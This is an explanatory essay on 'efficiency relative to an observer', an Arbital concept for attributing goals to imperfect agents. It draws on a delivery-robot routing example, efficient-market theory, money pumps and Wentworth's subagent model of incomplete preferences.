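# Efficiency relative to an observer: attributing a goal to an agent that misses gains

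## What it means to say an imperfect agent has a goal

Efficiency relative to an observer is a standard for deciding when an agent that makes mistakes still counts as pursuing a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set it out in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, and modelled it on the theory of efficient financial markets. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a delivery robot. Roughly, an agent is efficient relative to you, within some range of problems (its domain), if you cannot predict in which direction it will go wrong. The standard is needed because in decision theory, pursuing a goal means picking the best option every time. No real agent does that, yet people still find it useful to say that a chess program is trying to win.

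### Utility, expected utility and bounded agents

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers need not stand for money, pleasure or self-interest. Someone who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners has a utility function that gives the donation a higher number. When the agent does not know which outcome will follow, the theory ranks acts by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the act. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), where A is the act and o runs over the outcomes.

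The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance, so taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. Two people who rank every outcome alike can therefore both be right to act differently, so anyone inferring a goal from behaviour has to recover how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another as well as the order.

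Reading a goal off behaviour is goal attribution: describing what an agent does as the pursuit of a stated goal or utility function. The person who does the describing is the observer, who also has limited time and knowledge. The observer need not look inside the agent or ask it anything. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a lecture from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the case of a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants to save as many lives as possible. If no reshuffling of the money would save more lives, then an outsider can find a sum X such that the administrator bought everything that cost less than X per life saved and nothing that cost more. The administrator may never have thought of such a figure, and may find the idea repugnant. She still acts as if she had one. (Fitting some utility function to behaviour is cheap, since any behaviour fits one; the attribution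 has to do more than fit.)

The problem is the condition that no reshuffling would help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a perfect maximiser needs complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve an optimisation problem that is often very hard. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this maximiser with an agent that has the information and computing capacity living things actually have. An agent with such limits is called a bounded agent.

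Real agents fall short of the ideal even on very small problems. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, offers the reader £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader already accepts, so an ideal agent would know it at once, but nearly everyone fails to win the money. Storing beliefs is also a problem. An agent with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions would need, in the general case, a probability for each of 2^50 combinations of them, which is more than a quadrillion numbers, not counting its utilities.

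Some of these shortfalls are also sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in the 1960s that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to obey the theory fully, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that trying to account for the effort of thinking within the theory would always lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

### A robot with ten parcels

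Suppose a delivery robot leaves a depot with parcels for ten addresses. Its round ends at the last address, where a van collects it, and its makers say that it minimises the distance driven. It can visit the addresses in 10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second checks them all in about four thousandths of a second. With fifteen addresses it takes about 22 minutes, and with twenty it takes 77 years.

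Mathematicians have used cleverer methods than listing every order to find provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. But one such tour, through 85,900 points on a microchip, took more than 136 years of processor time. A delivery robot can't wait that long, so it uses a simpler method. The obvious one is to drive to the nearest address not yet visited, and repeat until none remain. Mertens (1999), in *TSP Algorithms in Action*, calls this the first method that almost everyone thinks of, and a poor one. Most of the route is fine, but it misses several stops early on and needs a few very long legs to reach them at the end.

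For example, nine of the ten addresses might stand along a straight road east of the depot, one every kilometre, with the tenth 1.5 km to the west. The first address to the east is the nearest at the start, and after each delivery the next address east is closer than the one to the west. So the robot drives 9 km east and then 10.5 km back for the last parcel, a total of 19.5 km. If it had gone west first, it would have driven 1.5 km and then 10.5 km east, a total of 12 km.

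The robot wasted 7.5 km. Is it still true that it minimises distance? If perfection is the test, it is not, but then it is not true of any courier or any route planner either, and the test fails to separate this robot from one that drives about at random. Several other tests are on offer:

- The robot minimises distance if it has a part that scores routes by their length and searches for the shortest.
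- It minimises distance if it does the best its hardware allows.
- It minimises distance if its routes come close enough to the shortest.
- It minimises distance if no one watching can say in advance where it will go wrong.

The test about watchers is efficiency relative to an observer. The other tests have defenders too, and the robot example shows where each one runs into difficulty.

*Ideal agent*, from the research group Dovetail, defines a utility maximiser by its structure, as an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. An engineer who opened up the delivery robot would find a part that compares distances, but only for the next leg, not the whole route. By this test the robot minimises something other than what its makers claim, which seems fair. But the test gives an awkward result if the factory computes the best routes beforehand and loads them into the robot as a table.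 The robot would then drive the shortest route every time, yet fail the test because no part of it searches for routes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about people. The principle of maximising expected utility specifies which acts to choose, but not how the agent arrives at them, so a habit that reliably picks the best act satisfies it, usually with less effort than a calculation would take.

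An agent has bounded optimality if it does the best that its hardware allows. An essay published by Edge describes this as optimising the algorithm that chooses actions, taking into account how long it runs, rather than optimising each action. The robot probably fails this standard too, because a program that first checks for a lone address on the far side of the depot would surely fit on the same chip. Confirming that a robot meets the standard would require knowing the best program its chip could run, which is often harder to find than the best route.

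We can at least measure closeness to the shortest route. *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis, 1977) divides the length of the tour found by the length of the shortest tour. The same division here gives 19.5 / 12, or about 1.6. But the ratio comes with no threshold, so we can't use it to determine whether a robot at 1.6 is pursuing short routes badly or pursuing something else.

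The test about watchers is odd in a different way, because its result can change while the robot stays the same. A dispatcher who has seen a few rounds will look at the map, notice the lone house to the west, and predict before the robot sets off that it will leave that house till last and do worse as a result. The robot therefore fails the test relative to the dispatcher, but it may pass relative to a passer-by, who won't make that prediction. One of the two speakers in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* accepts this and would call certain systems at most "agent-like with respect to you". Many readers will feel that whether a machine has a goal ought to be a fact about the machine. Answering them requires looking more closely at what the dispatcher knows, and then at what goal attributions are for.

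### Missed gains, real and apparent

A missed gain is an available option that would have served the agent's own goal better than the one it took. A shopper who forgets to buy the soap she wanted has missed a gain, but if she didn't buy it because she dislikes soap, she has missed nothing, even if her neighbours disagree. An apparent missed gain is an option that an observer believes, rightly or wrongly, would have been better. The dispatcher's west-first route is both an apparent and a real missed gain, but many apparent missed gains are not real.

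In parcel delivery, routing software can be the observer and a human driver the agent. Amazon computes an efficient route for each driver, and its drivers frequently leave it. The planning model scores each such detour as a loss. But the drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when the traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together, and the model contains little of this. Amazon took the drivers' knowledge seriously enough to launch a public competition on 15 March 2021. The *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge Data Set* records that the company asked entrants to build models whose routes reflect the tacit knowledge of seasoned drivers. Some drivers surely do take wrong turns, but a difference between the observer's best route and the agent's route doesn't by itself show which of them is at fault.

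The Arbital page separates two ways the observer can be wrong. The option he favoured may have a flaw he did not see, such as a bridge closed to robots, or the option the agent took may be better than he realised, perhaps because the longer route has a charging point. How likely these explanations are, compared with a mistake by the agent, depends on the agent. One reader of the page, commenting on Google Maps, guessed that when it seems to be sending you somewhere stupid, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it really is. This is only a guess, but it is the right kind to make, and the figure should be lower when the person judging the route is new to the city than when he has driven a taxi there for twenty years.

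An agent can miss a real gain that nobody could have pointed out in time. The walker took her umbrella because the chance of rain was 0.6. The day stayed dry, so she ended up with 5 when she could have had 10. Anyone could see this by evening, but nobody with the same forecast could have advised her better that morning. Suppose a man with the same preferences takes his umbrella every day, even when the chance of rain is only 0.1. Leaving it behind on such a day would score 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, but he settles for 5. His friends can predict that he will keep making this mistake, and that he will always err by taking the umbrella too often. An error is systematic if an observer can predict its direction before it happens, as with the robot's treatment of lone addresses.

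Prediction in this sense requires more than a general suspicion. On a round of forty addresses, anyone who knows the nearest-first shortcut can be confident that the robot will not find the shortest route, but this is of little use to someone who cannot name a shorter one. The dispatcher's ability to look at the map and describe a better round before the robot leaves counts against the robot's efficiency relative to her.

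### What a goal is for

People attribute goals in order to predict what an agent will do in situations they have not yet seen it face. Suppose the council closes a street tomorrow. A log of last month's rounds contains nothing about closures, but an observer who believes that the robot minimises distance can predict that it will take the shortest way round. The same belief also lets the observer predict the robot's route if the depot moves or the robot starts work in another town. Attributing the goal is useful because one short sentence replaces an endless list of particular expectations.

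How well a statement of an agent's goal describes the agent depends on whether the observer can improve the statement. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine of 1985 with one of 2015. A decent amateur watching the older engine might notice that it moves its queen more often than winning requires. For that amateur, "it plays to win, and it overuses its queen" predicts the engine's moves better than "it plays to win". The same amateur cannot improve on "it plays to win" for the newer engine. If it makes a move that looks bad to him, his best conclusion is that he has misjudged the position. He cannot predict its next move, or he would be as strong as it is, but he can predict with some confidence who will win.

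The delivery robot falls between these engines, and its exact place depends on the observer. Its makers say it minimises distance, but the dispatcher has a more accurate description, which is that it goes to the nearest address each time. The two descriptions lead to similar routes on most maps, but on a map with a lone house to the west the routes differ by 7.5 km. She would be foolish to plan tomorrow's van pick-up on the assumption that the robot minimises distance. The passer-by has seen it take sensible routes on most days and a puzzling one now and then. He has no way to correct the makers' description, so "it minimises distance" remains his best forecast.

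## The definition and the market theory behind it

The verdict on the delivery robot depends on who is judging, and economists have worked with verdicts like this for decades. When they call a market efficient, they mean that traders with certain information can't profit from that information, though better informed traders might.

### Markets that only some traders can beat

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains the basic argument with an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he enjoyed Super Mario Bros. (The website accompanies a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote.) The people who sell him the shares have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance knew of the game and the shares stood at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would buy them quickly, pushing the price up until they were no longer a bargain. By the time a fact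 is common knowledge, the price usually reflects it, so the $14.81 the uncle pays probably already accounts for the game's appeal.

The price can still turn out to be badly wrong. Nintendo may announce a hit or a flop next week, and the shares will jump or slump. But the uncle has no good reason to expect the price to move one way rather than the other on average. Economists often express this as a martingale condition:

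E[P(t+1) − P(t) | P(t), P(t−1), …] = 0

Here P(t) is the price on day t. Given every price so far, the expected change by tomorrow is zero. A price can meet this condition even when a fall is much more likely than a rise. Suppose a share costs £100 and has a 75 per cent chance of falling to £90 tomorrow and a 25 per cent chance of rising to £130. The average change is 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0, so a trader who always bets on the fall will win three bets in four but make nothing in the long run. Arbital recommends suspicion towards anyone who earns steady money by selling options, which are a kind of insurance against price moves. The seller may collect small premiums for years and lose them all in one crash.

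In 1978 the economist Michael Jensen called a market efficient with respect to a set of information if no one can make economic profits by trading on it (Park and Irwin, 2004, *The Profitability of Technical Analysis*). Economic profits are what remains after deducting the costs of trading and a fair reward for risk. Risk has to be deducted because most investors dislike it and will hold shares only if they expect a return, so share prices can rise on average without anyone making a mistake.

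Jensen distinguished three sets of information: past prices alone, everything public, and everything that anyone knows. We can picture them as three traders, one with a price chart, one who also reads the company accounts, and one who sits on the board. A price can be efficient relative to the chart reader while the director makes money from it. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, cites evidence that corporate insiders do have information that prices don't fully reflect. (Eugene Fama's earlier survey, from 1970, gave economists their standard definition of an efficient market, as one in which prices always fully reflect the available information.)

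Traders also differ in what they can do with information, and perhaps only one of two people reading the same accounts knows how to make a forecast from them. Timmermann and Granger (2004), in *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting*, therefore define efficiency relative to the information, the forecasting models available at the time, and the methods for searching among those models. Someone who invents a new model may profit from it for a while without contradicting the claim that the market is efficient, because the model wasn't among those available. Kahra, Schadewitz and Blevins (2005), in *Chasing Trends down Wall Street*, describe a honeymoon period that ends once the method becomes widely known.

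This could make the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders can attribute any trader's success to a model that wasn't yet available. Testers can guard against this only by fixing the terms of the test beforehand. According to Kahra and colleagues, Timmermann and Granger want every test to specify the models, the search method, the information, the fair reward for risk, and the costs and restrictions of trading.

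Kahra and colleagues tried a trend-following rule on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1940 onwards. The rule did poorly for the first twenty years. It then did better than holding the index until about 1980, when it stopped working. They suggest that other traders may have discovered the pattern by then, or that the market changed in ways their model couldn't capture. The rule's success may also have been luck, since it worked in only one of three twenty-year periods.

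### Traders with short and long memories

Markets can look different even to traders who see the same prices and could in principle use the same methods. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to given resources, such as computing time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. The paper applies this definition to memory, measured as the number of past daily price changes that a strategy can take into account.

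The simplest case of the construction runs in blocks of three days. Each day the price rises or falls by one. Coin tosses decide the direction on the first two days of a block. On the third day, the price rises if the first two days matched and falls if they differed. A trader who remembers only yesterday can't profit from this market, because whatever happened yesterday, today's price is equally likely to rise or fall. A trader who remembers two days can bet on a rise after a match and on a fall after a mismatch. She doesn't know where each block begins, so she bets every day. She is right half the time on the first two days of a block and always right on the third, so she wins two bets in three overall.

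The same construction works for a memory of any length if more coin tosses come before the day that depends on them. For every m, there is a market that a strategy with a memory of m + 1 days can beat but no strategy with a memory of m days can. Hasanhodzic and colleagues think real markets are roughly like this, and that a hedge fund with powerful computers may profit from a market that looks efficient to a day-trader.

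They also found that traders with short memories can create profits for those with long ones. In their model, a correct bet shrinks the price change that it exploits. In one market they constructed, the best long-memory strategy gains 2 per cycle, but 4 if a short-memory strategy has traded first. The short-memory strategy can exploit only one of two similar points in the cycle, so it shrinks the price change at that point, and the long-memory strategy can then tell the two apart. If another long-memory strategy trades first, it changes both points in the same way and the gain stays at 2. The model is very simple, since strategies take turns, trading is free, and gains measure only whether bets were right, not how much they won. But it shows that whether a trader can beat a market may depend on the limits of the traders who came before.

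### The joint-hypothesis problem

To say that a price is wrong, an economist needs some idea of the right price. Suppose that shares paying high dividends return 9 per cent a year on average and other shares return 6 per cent. An investor who knew this could have predicted which shares would do better. The market may therefore be inefficient, or the high-dividend shares may carry a risk for which investors reasonably demand an extra 3 per cent. The returns alone don't show which explanation is correct, because the economist is testing both the assumption that the market is efficient and a particular model of fair returns. If the test fails, either may be wrong. This is the joint-hypothesis problem, and Fama concludes from it that market efficiency "per se is not testable".

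Fama was writing during a dispute over why share returns are partly predictable. Researchers had found that the predictable part is small over days and weeks but makes up as much as 40 per cent of the variance of returns over periods of two to ten years. Some economists attributed this to irrational bubbles, and others to rational changes in the return that investors demand, which might well be higher in a recession. Fama leaned towards the rational explanation, partly because the pattern appeared in both bonds and shares and followed business conditions in a plausible way. But he admitted that the tests had not established this and probably never could.

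A market can also pass a test of efficiency when its prices are wrong. The economists Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers described a share price that wanders far from the share's true worth and takes years to return. Its daily movements look almost random, so a trader who looks at short periods finds nothing to exploit. Fama thought that studies of how prices react to announcements come closest to avoiding the joint-hypothesis problem, and that their evidence mostly supports efficiency. The choice of model matters little in these studies because any reasonable model of fair returns predicts almost no return over a day or two.

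The same problem affects anyone who judges an agent. If the delivery robot takes a long way round, it may be failing to minimise distance or successfully avoiding hills. The dispatcher can call the detour an error only if she assumes a goal for the robot, so any test for errors also tests that assumption. She is in a better position than Fama if the makers have told her what they built the robot to do, but few observers have such a specification.

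### The definition for agents

Yudkowsky replaced the market with any agent, and the set of information with a person. According to Arbital, an agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Your predictions draw on your information, your ways of modelling the world and your ability to search for better ideas, so the agent must be able to match you in all three. If it could never consider a hypothesis that you use successfully, or never think of a kind of plan that you can think of, you would eventually predict one of its errors.

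The definition has two forms. The epistemic form is about estimates, and we can write it as:

E[X − estimate | what the observer knows] = 0

X is the true value of whatever the agent is estimating. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human, would not get this number exactly right. But it would be odd to predict that it will guess 10 per cent too low because it has forgotten how light hydrogen atoms are, since it can think of that as easily as we can.

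Zero average error over all cases does not make an agent efficient. Suppose the delivery robot's forecasts of how long each round will take are ten minutes too low on wet days and ten minutes too high on dry ones. If half the days are wet, the errors cancel, but the robot is still inefficient relative to anyone who can see the weather. Once an observer hears a forecast, it also becomes part of what she knows. Suppose she expects a round to take 80 minutes, then hears a forecast of 100 from a robot that is epistemically efficient relative to her. She should now expect 100, because averaging the two numbers to get 90 would mean expecting the robot's forecast to be ten minutes too high.

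The instrumental form is about choices:

E[U(a) | agent chose a] ≥ E[U(b) | agent chose a], for every strategy b that the observer can think of

U is the agent's own utility function and a is what it chose. After learning the agent's choice, the observer estimates how well it will serve the agent's goal and compares it with every alternative she can think of. If she expects none of them to do better, the agent is instrumentally efficient relative to her. Both forms depend on the conditions in the one-sentence definition, some of which are easy to misread.

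The agent's error must be real, so E has to stand for more than the observer's opinion. The uncle's stubbornness about Nintendo is not enough to make the stock market inefficient relative to him. He has to be right, in the sense that people with his information who bet as he does would make money on average. In practice, an observer has only her own expectations to go on, so she may be mistaken when she judges an agent inefficient.

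She also has to be able to predict the error before it happens. People find it hard to hold themselves to this condition because patterns are so easy to find afterwards. Park and Irwin reviewed 92 studies, from 1988 to 2004, of rules for trading on past prices and similar data. The rules made money in 58 studies, didn't in 24, and had mixed results in 10. Park and Irwin warn that most of the studies had problems, such as choosing the rule after looking at the data. If someone tries a hundred worthless rules on old prices, the best of them will do rather well by chance, so the 58 positive results are weaker evidence against efficiency than they appear.

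The domain restricts the observer as well as the agent. If the domain is choosing a route, the dispatcher can't object that the robot should have phoned the customer and asked him to collect his parcel. Efficiency is easy to achieve in a narrow domain. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player is efficient relative to everyone in that game, but we learn very little about the player from this. Yudkowsky would call an agent simply "efficient" if it were efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, and he thinks such an agent would almost surely be a superintelligence.

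The observer must judge by the agent's preferences rather than her own. An agent can be efficient in pursuing a goal that the observer finds pointless or repugnant. The word "efficient" can obscure this because it sounds like praise. If Anyone Builds It describes people arguing about whether markets are wise and just, when the theory claims only that they are hard to exploit, and it suggests that "inexploitable prices" would have been a better term. In 1992 the economist Burton Malkiel proposed a test for markets, which Franzoni (2026) includes in a finance course: whether prices would stay the same if every trader learned the information. A similar test works for the shopper from the last section. If you tell her that she has left without soap and she turns back for it, she had missed a gain according to her own preferences.

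Finally, the better strategy has to be available to the agent. A drone could cross the river anywhere, but the robot has to use the bridge. The agent doesn't need to have had the observer's information, however. If the dispatcher hears on the radio whenever the bridge is shut, and the robot, which has no radio, drives there every time, it is making an error that she can predict. It is then inefficient relative to her, even if its reasoning is faultless. A share price can be inefficient relative to a director of the company for the same reason.

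### Judging a choice after learning it

The phrase "agent chose a" appears on both sides of the inequality, and leaving it out would change many verdicts. Suppose the robot can reach an address by two routes. The bridge route is 10 km when the bridge is open and 20 km when it is shut and the robot has to turn back. The ring road is always 14 km. The bridge is shut one day in ten, and the dispatcher can't tell which. If she picked the route herself, she would choose the bridge every day, because it would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 km. By that calculation, the robot makes a mistake whenever it takes the ring road.

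But this robot does have a radio, and it takes the ring road only when it hears that the bridge is shut. Once she learns that it has taken the ring road, she should therefore expect the bridge route to be 20 km and agree that the 14 km ring road is better. She was comparing the routes using what she knew before the robot chose, but the definition requires her to use what she knows after learning its choice.

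This works even if the robot makes mistakes. Suppose its radio is faulty, so that it takes the ring road every day the bridge is shut and also on one in twenty of the days the bridge is open. Over 1,000 days it will take the ring road 145 times, 100 of them rightly and 45 wrongly. If the dispatcher overruled it on all 145 days, it would drive an average of (100 × 20 + 45 × 10) / 145 ≈ 16.9 km instead of 14. She does better not to overrule it, even though she knows it is wrong on nearly a third of those days.

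If the radio were worse, and the robot took the ring road on one in five of the days when the bridge is open, she would see 280 ring-road trips, 180 of them mistaken. Overruling the robot every time would reduce the average to (100 × 20 + 180 × 10) / 280 ≈ 13.6 km, which is less than 14 km, so this robot is inefficient relative to her. The robot with the better radio is efficient relative to her but not relative to a colleague who also has a good radio, because he can identify the 45 days when the robot is wrong.

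### Where choices differ from prices

Errors in a price can average zero because a price can be too high or too low, but a choice can never be better than the best option, so its errors all go in one direction. In the example with the better radio, the robot drives 4 km too far on 45 of the 145 days, so the dispatcher can expect it to waste about 1.2 km each time it takes the ring road. If knowing the direction of the error were enough to make an agent inefficient, every imperfect agent would be inefficient relative to anyone who knew it was imperfect, and the definition would be useless for bounded agents.

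So for choices, predicting the direction of an error has to mean naming the better option. E[max U(b)], the average utility of whatever turns out to be best each day, can be higher than E[U(a)] even when no single strategy b has a higher average than a. The dispatcher has to give an instruction that the robot could carry out using what she knows. "Take whichever route is shortest today" doesn't meet that requirement, because it doesn't identify the route.

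Suppose two delivery robots each have a round that could be done in 20 km. The first drives 21 km every day, wasting the extra kilometre in different places that no observer can predict. The second drives 20.2 km because it always turns left at a junction where turning right would save 200 metres. The dispatcher knows about the junction, so the second robot is inefficient relative to her and the first is not, even though the second wastes only a fifth as much.

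Whether this result is acceptable depends on what the verdict is for. The owner pays for the electricity and would prefer the second robot, especially since a single instruction about the junction would make it perfect. But efficiency relative to an observer does not measure how much an agent wastes. An observer who wants to predict which way each robot will turn can add "except at that junction" to her description of the second robot, and has nothing to add to her description of the first.

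The first robot also shows that an agent can pass one form of the definition and fail the other. Suppose the robot forecasts each morning that it will drive 20 km. The dispatcher can't name a better route, so the robot's choices pass the instrumental form. But she can predict that the forecast will be 1 km too low, so the robot's estimates fail the epistemic form.

The definition, read strictly, doesn't allow even trivial errors, so the second robot would still fail if it wasted one metre at the junction instead of 200. Economists allow for small errors by counting costs, and Fama prefers a version of market efficiency in which prices reflect information only up to the point where acting on it stops being worthwhile. We could make the same allowance for agents by ignoring any correction that would take more effort to find and deliver than it would save. The Arbital article sets no such limit,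 but its examples involve errors of 10 per cent, which suggests that Yudkowsky wasn't worried about such small errors.

Markets and agents also become efficient for different reasons, if they do so at all. In a market, rivals make money from each error and remove it in the process. A lone agent has to correct itself. One reader of the Arbital page turned this into a short proof. If an agent corrects every bias it knows about, and predicts its own errors better than you do, then it has already predicted and corrected any error you could predict, so no such error remains. The argument works, but the second assumption is strong, because most people, including the man who always takes his umbrella, have friends who see their mistakes more clearly than they do.

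### Share prices and the companies behind them

Stock markets are a familiar example of epistemic efficiency but not of instrumental efficiency, because a market price is a number, not a choice between plans. Arbital illustrates this with a new kind of nuclear plant, a liquid fluoride thorium reactor. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to set up a market that would design the plant so well that we could dismiss anyone who claimed to have a better design. Traders could perhaps bet on how each of several known designs would perform, and the builders could pick the favourite, but somebody would still have to think of the designs. The nearest thing to an example of instrumental efficiency is a strong chess program relative to an ordinary player, and that covers only chess.

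Yudkowsky argues that companies aren't instrumentally efficient, even though they choose between plans and operate in markets. People often claim that a company could do 10 per cent better by changing a particular policy, on any reasonable measure of its goal, such as the present value of its future profits. We can't dismiss these claims as we would dismiss the uncle's tip about Nintendo. A company's shares often jump when it corrects a mistake that many investors had recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive.

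This need not mean that the share price was wrong too. Suppose a share would be worth £100 if the present chief executive stayed and £120 if almost anyone else replaced him, and that investors see a 10 per cent chance of the board removing him this year. The price should then be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 120 = £102. If he goes, it rises by £18, and if he stays, it falls by £2. The expected change is 0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so an investor can't make money merely by knowing that he is bad at his job. The price therefore passes the epistemic form, although the company fails the instrumental form because every investor can name a better option for it.

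The difference is who can act on the knowledge. An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, which helps to correct the price. If she thinks the chief executive should go, she can complain, but she can't sack him and keep the £18. A bidder could buy the whole company and sack him, but the other shareholders would hold out for a price close to £120 and the bid itself would be expensive, so the mistake can go on for years.

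Share prices also combine the judgements of many people. Pesaran, in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, shows that a market can be efficient even when individual investors are irrational, provided that their errors are only weakly related. Some investors pay too much and others too little, so their mistakes largely cancel. Periods of euphoria or gloom threaten this condition, because many investors then err in the same direction. A board of ten people who have worked together for years has a similar problem all the time, because its members tend to make the same errors, and it usually has to settle on one plan.

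Yudkowsky adds that if economic theory did predict that companies were efficient, we could get the best nuclear plant any human could imagine by writing a contract that pays a company according to the quality of its design. Few people who have commissioned a large building would believe this. He raised the point because some writers compare corporations to superintelligent machines and suggest that both are equally dangerous. One commenter on the Arbital page replied that efficiency has little bearing on that comparison, because a system can do most of the things that worry people without being efficient. A system can also have a goal without being efficient. The company with the bad chief executive is inefficient relative to its investors, but they can still predict that it will raise its prices when demand is strong and close a factory that loses money, because it is trying to make a profit.

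## Losses others can extract and gains the agent passes up

The company with the bad chief executive is poorer than it could have been, but nobody collects the money it wastes. Other agents make mistakes that an outsider can repeatedly profit from. People who argue about whether capable agents must have utility functions often treat these two failures as one, which causes much of their disagreement.

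### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it began with. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the example of a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. In each city, she will pay $50 for a taxi to the one she prefers to it. If she starts in Berkeley, three rides bring her back there with $150 less, and she may then be willing to repeat the trip.

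No utility function over cities describes her preferences. It would need U(San Francisco) > U(Berkeley), U(San Jose) > U(San Francisco) and U(Berkeley) > U(San Jose), which together make U(Berkeley) greater than itself. We can still say she has lost something if she also wants money, because she ended up back in Berkeley with less of it. A taxi driver who knows her preferences can predict all three fares and name a better plan, staying in Berkeley, so she is inefficient relative to the driver.

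Some money pumps are harder to spot. In a version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone with both preferences can't be maximizing expected utility over winnings. If U($0) = 0, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.09 × U($5m) > 0.1 × U($1m), and multiplying by ten gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

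A dealer can take money from such a person using two ten-sided dice and a switch. The dice give a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, she wins $1 million on 90 to 99, and with the switch at B, she wins $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and she pays a penny to move it to B. The dealer then rolls the tens digit. If it is a 9, A now guarantees $1 million and B gives a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. If it is anything else, she wins nothing in either position. Either way, she ends up one or two pennies worse off than if she had left the switch at A.

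### Refusing both halves of a good deal

Suppose a system has 10 mushrooms and 10 peppers and would like more of each. It refuses an offer of 1 pepper for 1 mushroom, then refuses an offer of 2 mushrooms for 1 pepper. If it had accepted both, it would have had 9 mushrooms and 11 peppers after the first trade, and 11 mushrooms and 10 peppers after the second. By refusing, it ends up with one fewer mushroom than it could have had, although no one has taken anything from it.

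If the system valued each vegetable at a fixed rate, its two refusals would be consistent only if mushrooms were worthless to it. Refusing to give a mushroom for a pepper implies that a pepper is worth no more to it than one mushroom, while refusing to give a pepper for two mushrooms implies that a pepper is worth at least two. But the rates needn't be fixed. A cook who has ten of each vegetable and puts one of each in every sandwich could sensibly refuse either trade alone, since each would leave him with enough for only nine sandwiches. If he knows that both offers are coming, though, he should accept both as long as he has any use for the extra mushroom he would end up with.

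An agent has weak efficiency if no one can drain resources from it by a money pump. It has strong efficiency if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. Weak efficiency can be very easy to achieve, since an agent that refuses every trade has it.

### Why being hard to drain is not enough

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Continuity rules out any outcome so good or so bad that nothing could outweigh even the smallest chance of it. The taxi loop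 breaks transitivity and the Allais choices break independence, but neither example tests completeness.

*Why Subagents?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019), describes a pizza eater who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese and likes both toppings together best. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or vice versa. Its preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. It isn't indifferent between the two pizzas, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap them back and forth for free.

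The eater behaves like a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, each with a veto. Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options can be represented by a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change, though the committee as a whole may not have a utility function.

Suppose the eater has pepperoni and would refuse to swap it for mushroom. Suppose it would also refuse to swap mushroom for pepperoni plus a dollar, because an extra dollar isn't enough to make it prefer the pepperoni. If someone offers both swaps in turn, it turns down the first, never reaches the second, and ends with pepperoni when it could have had pepperoni and a dollar. To avoid every loss of this kind, it must be willing to make at least one of the two swaps, however small the bonus, so it must be able to compare every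 pair of pizzas. An agent that judges each trade by itself therefore needs complete preferences to avoid passing up sure gains, though it doesn't need them to avoid money pumps.

### Alice and Bob's market

Wentworth was mainly interested in markets, which are famously hard to exploit. Suppose Alice will give two mushrooms for a pepper, Bob will give two peppers for a mushroom, and between them they own 100 of each. If Alice owns everything, she will accept an outsider's offer of 10 peppers for 10 mushrooms, but if Bob owns everything, he will refuse it. A utility function over the market's total stock would therefore have to rank 110 peppers and 90 mushrooms both above and below 100 of each. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent.

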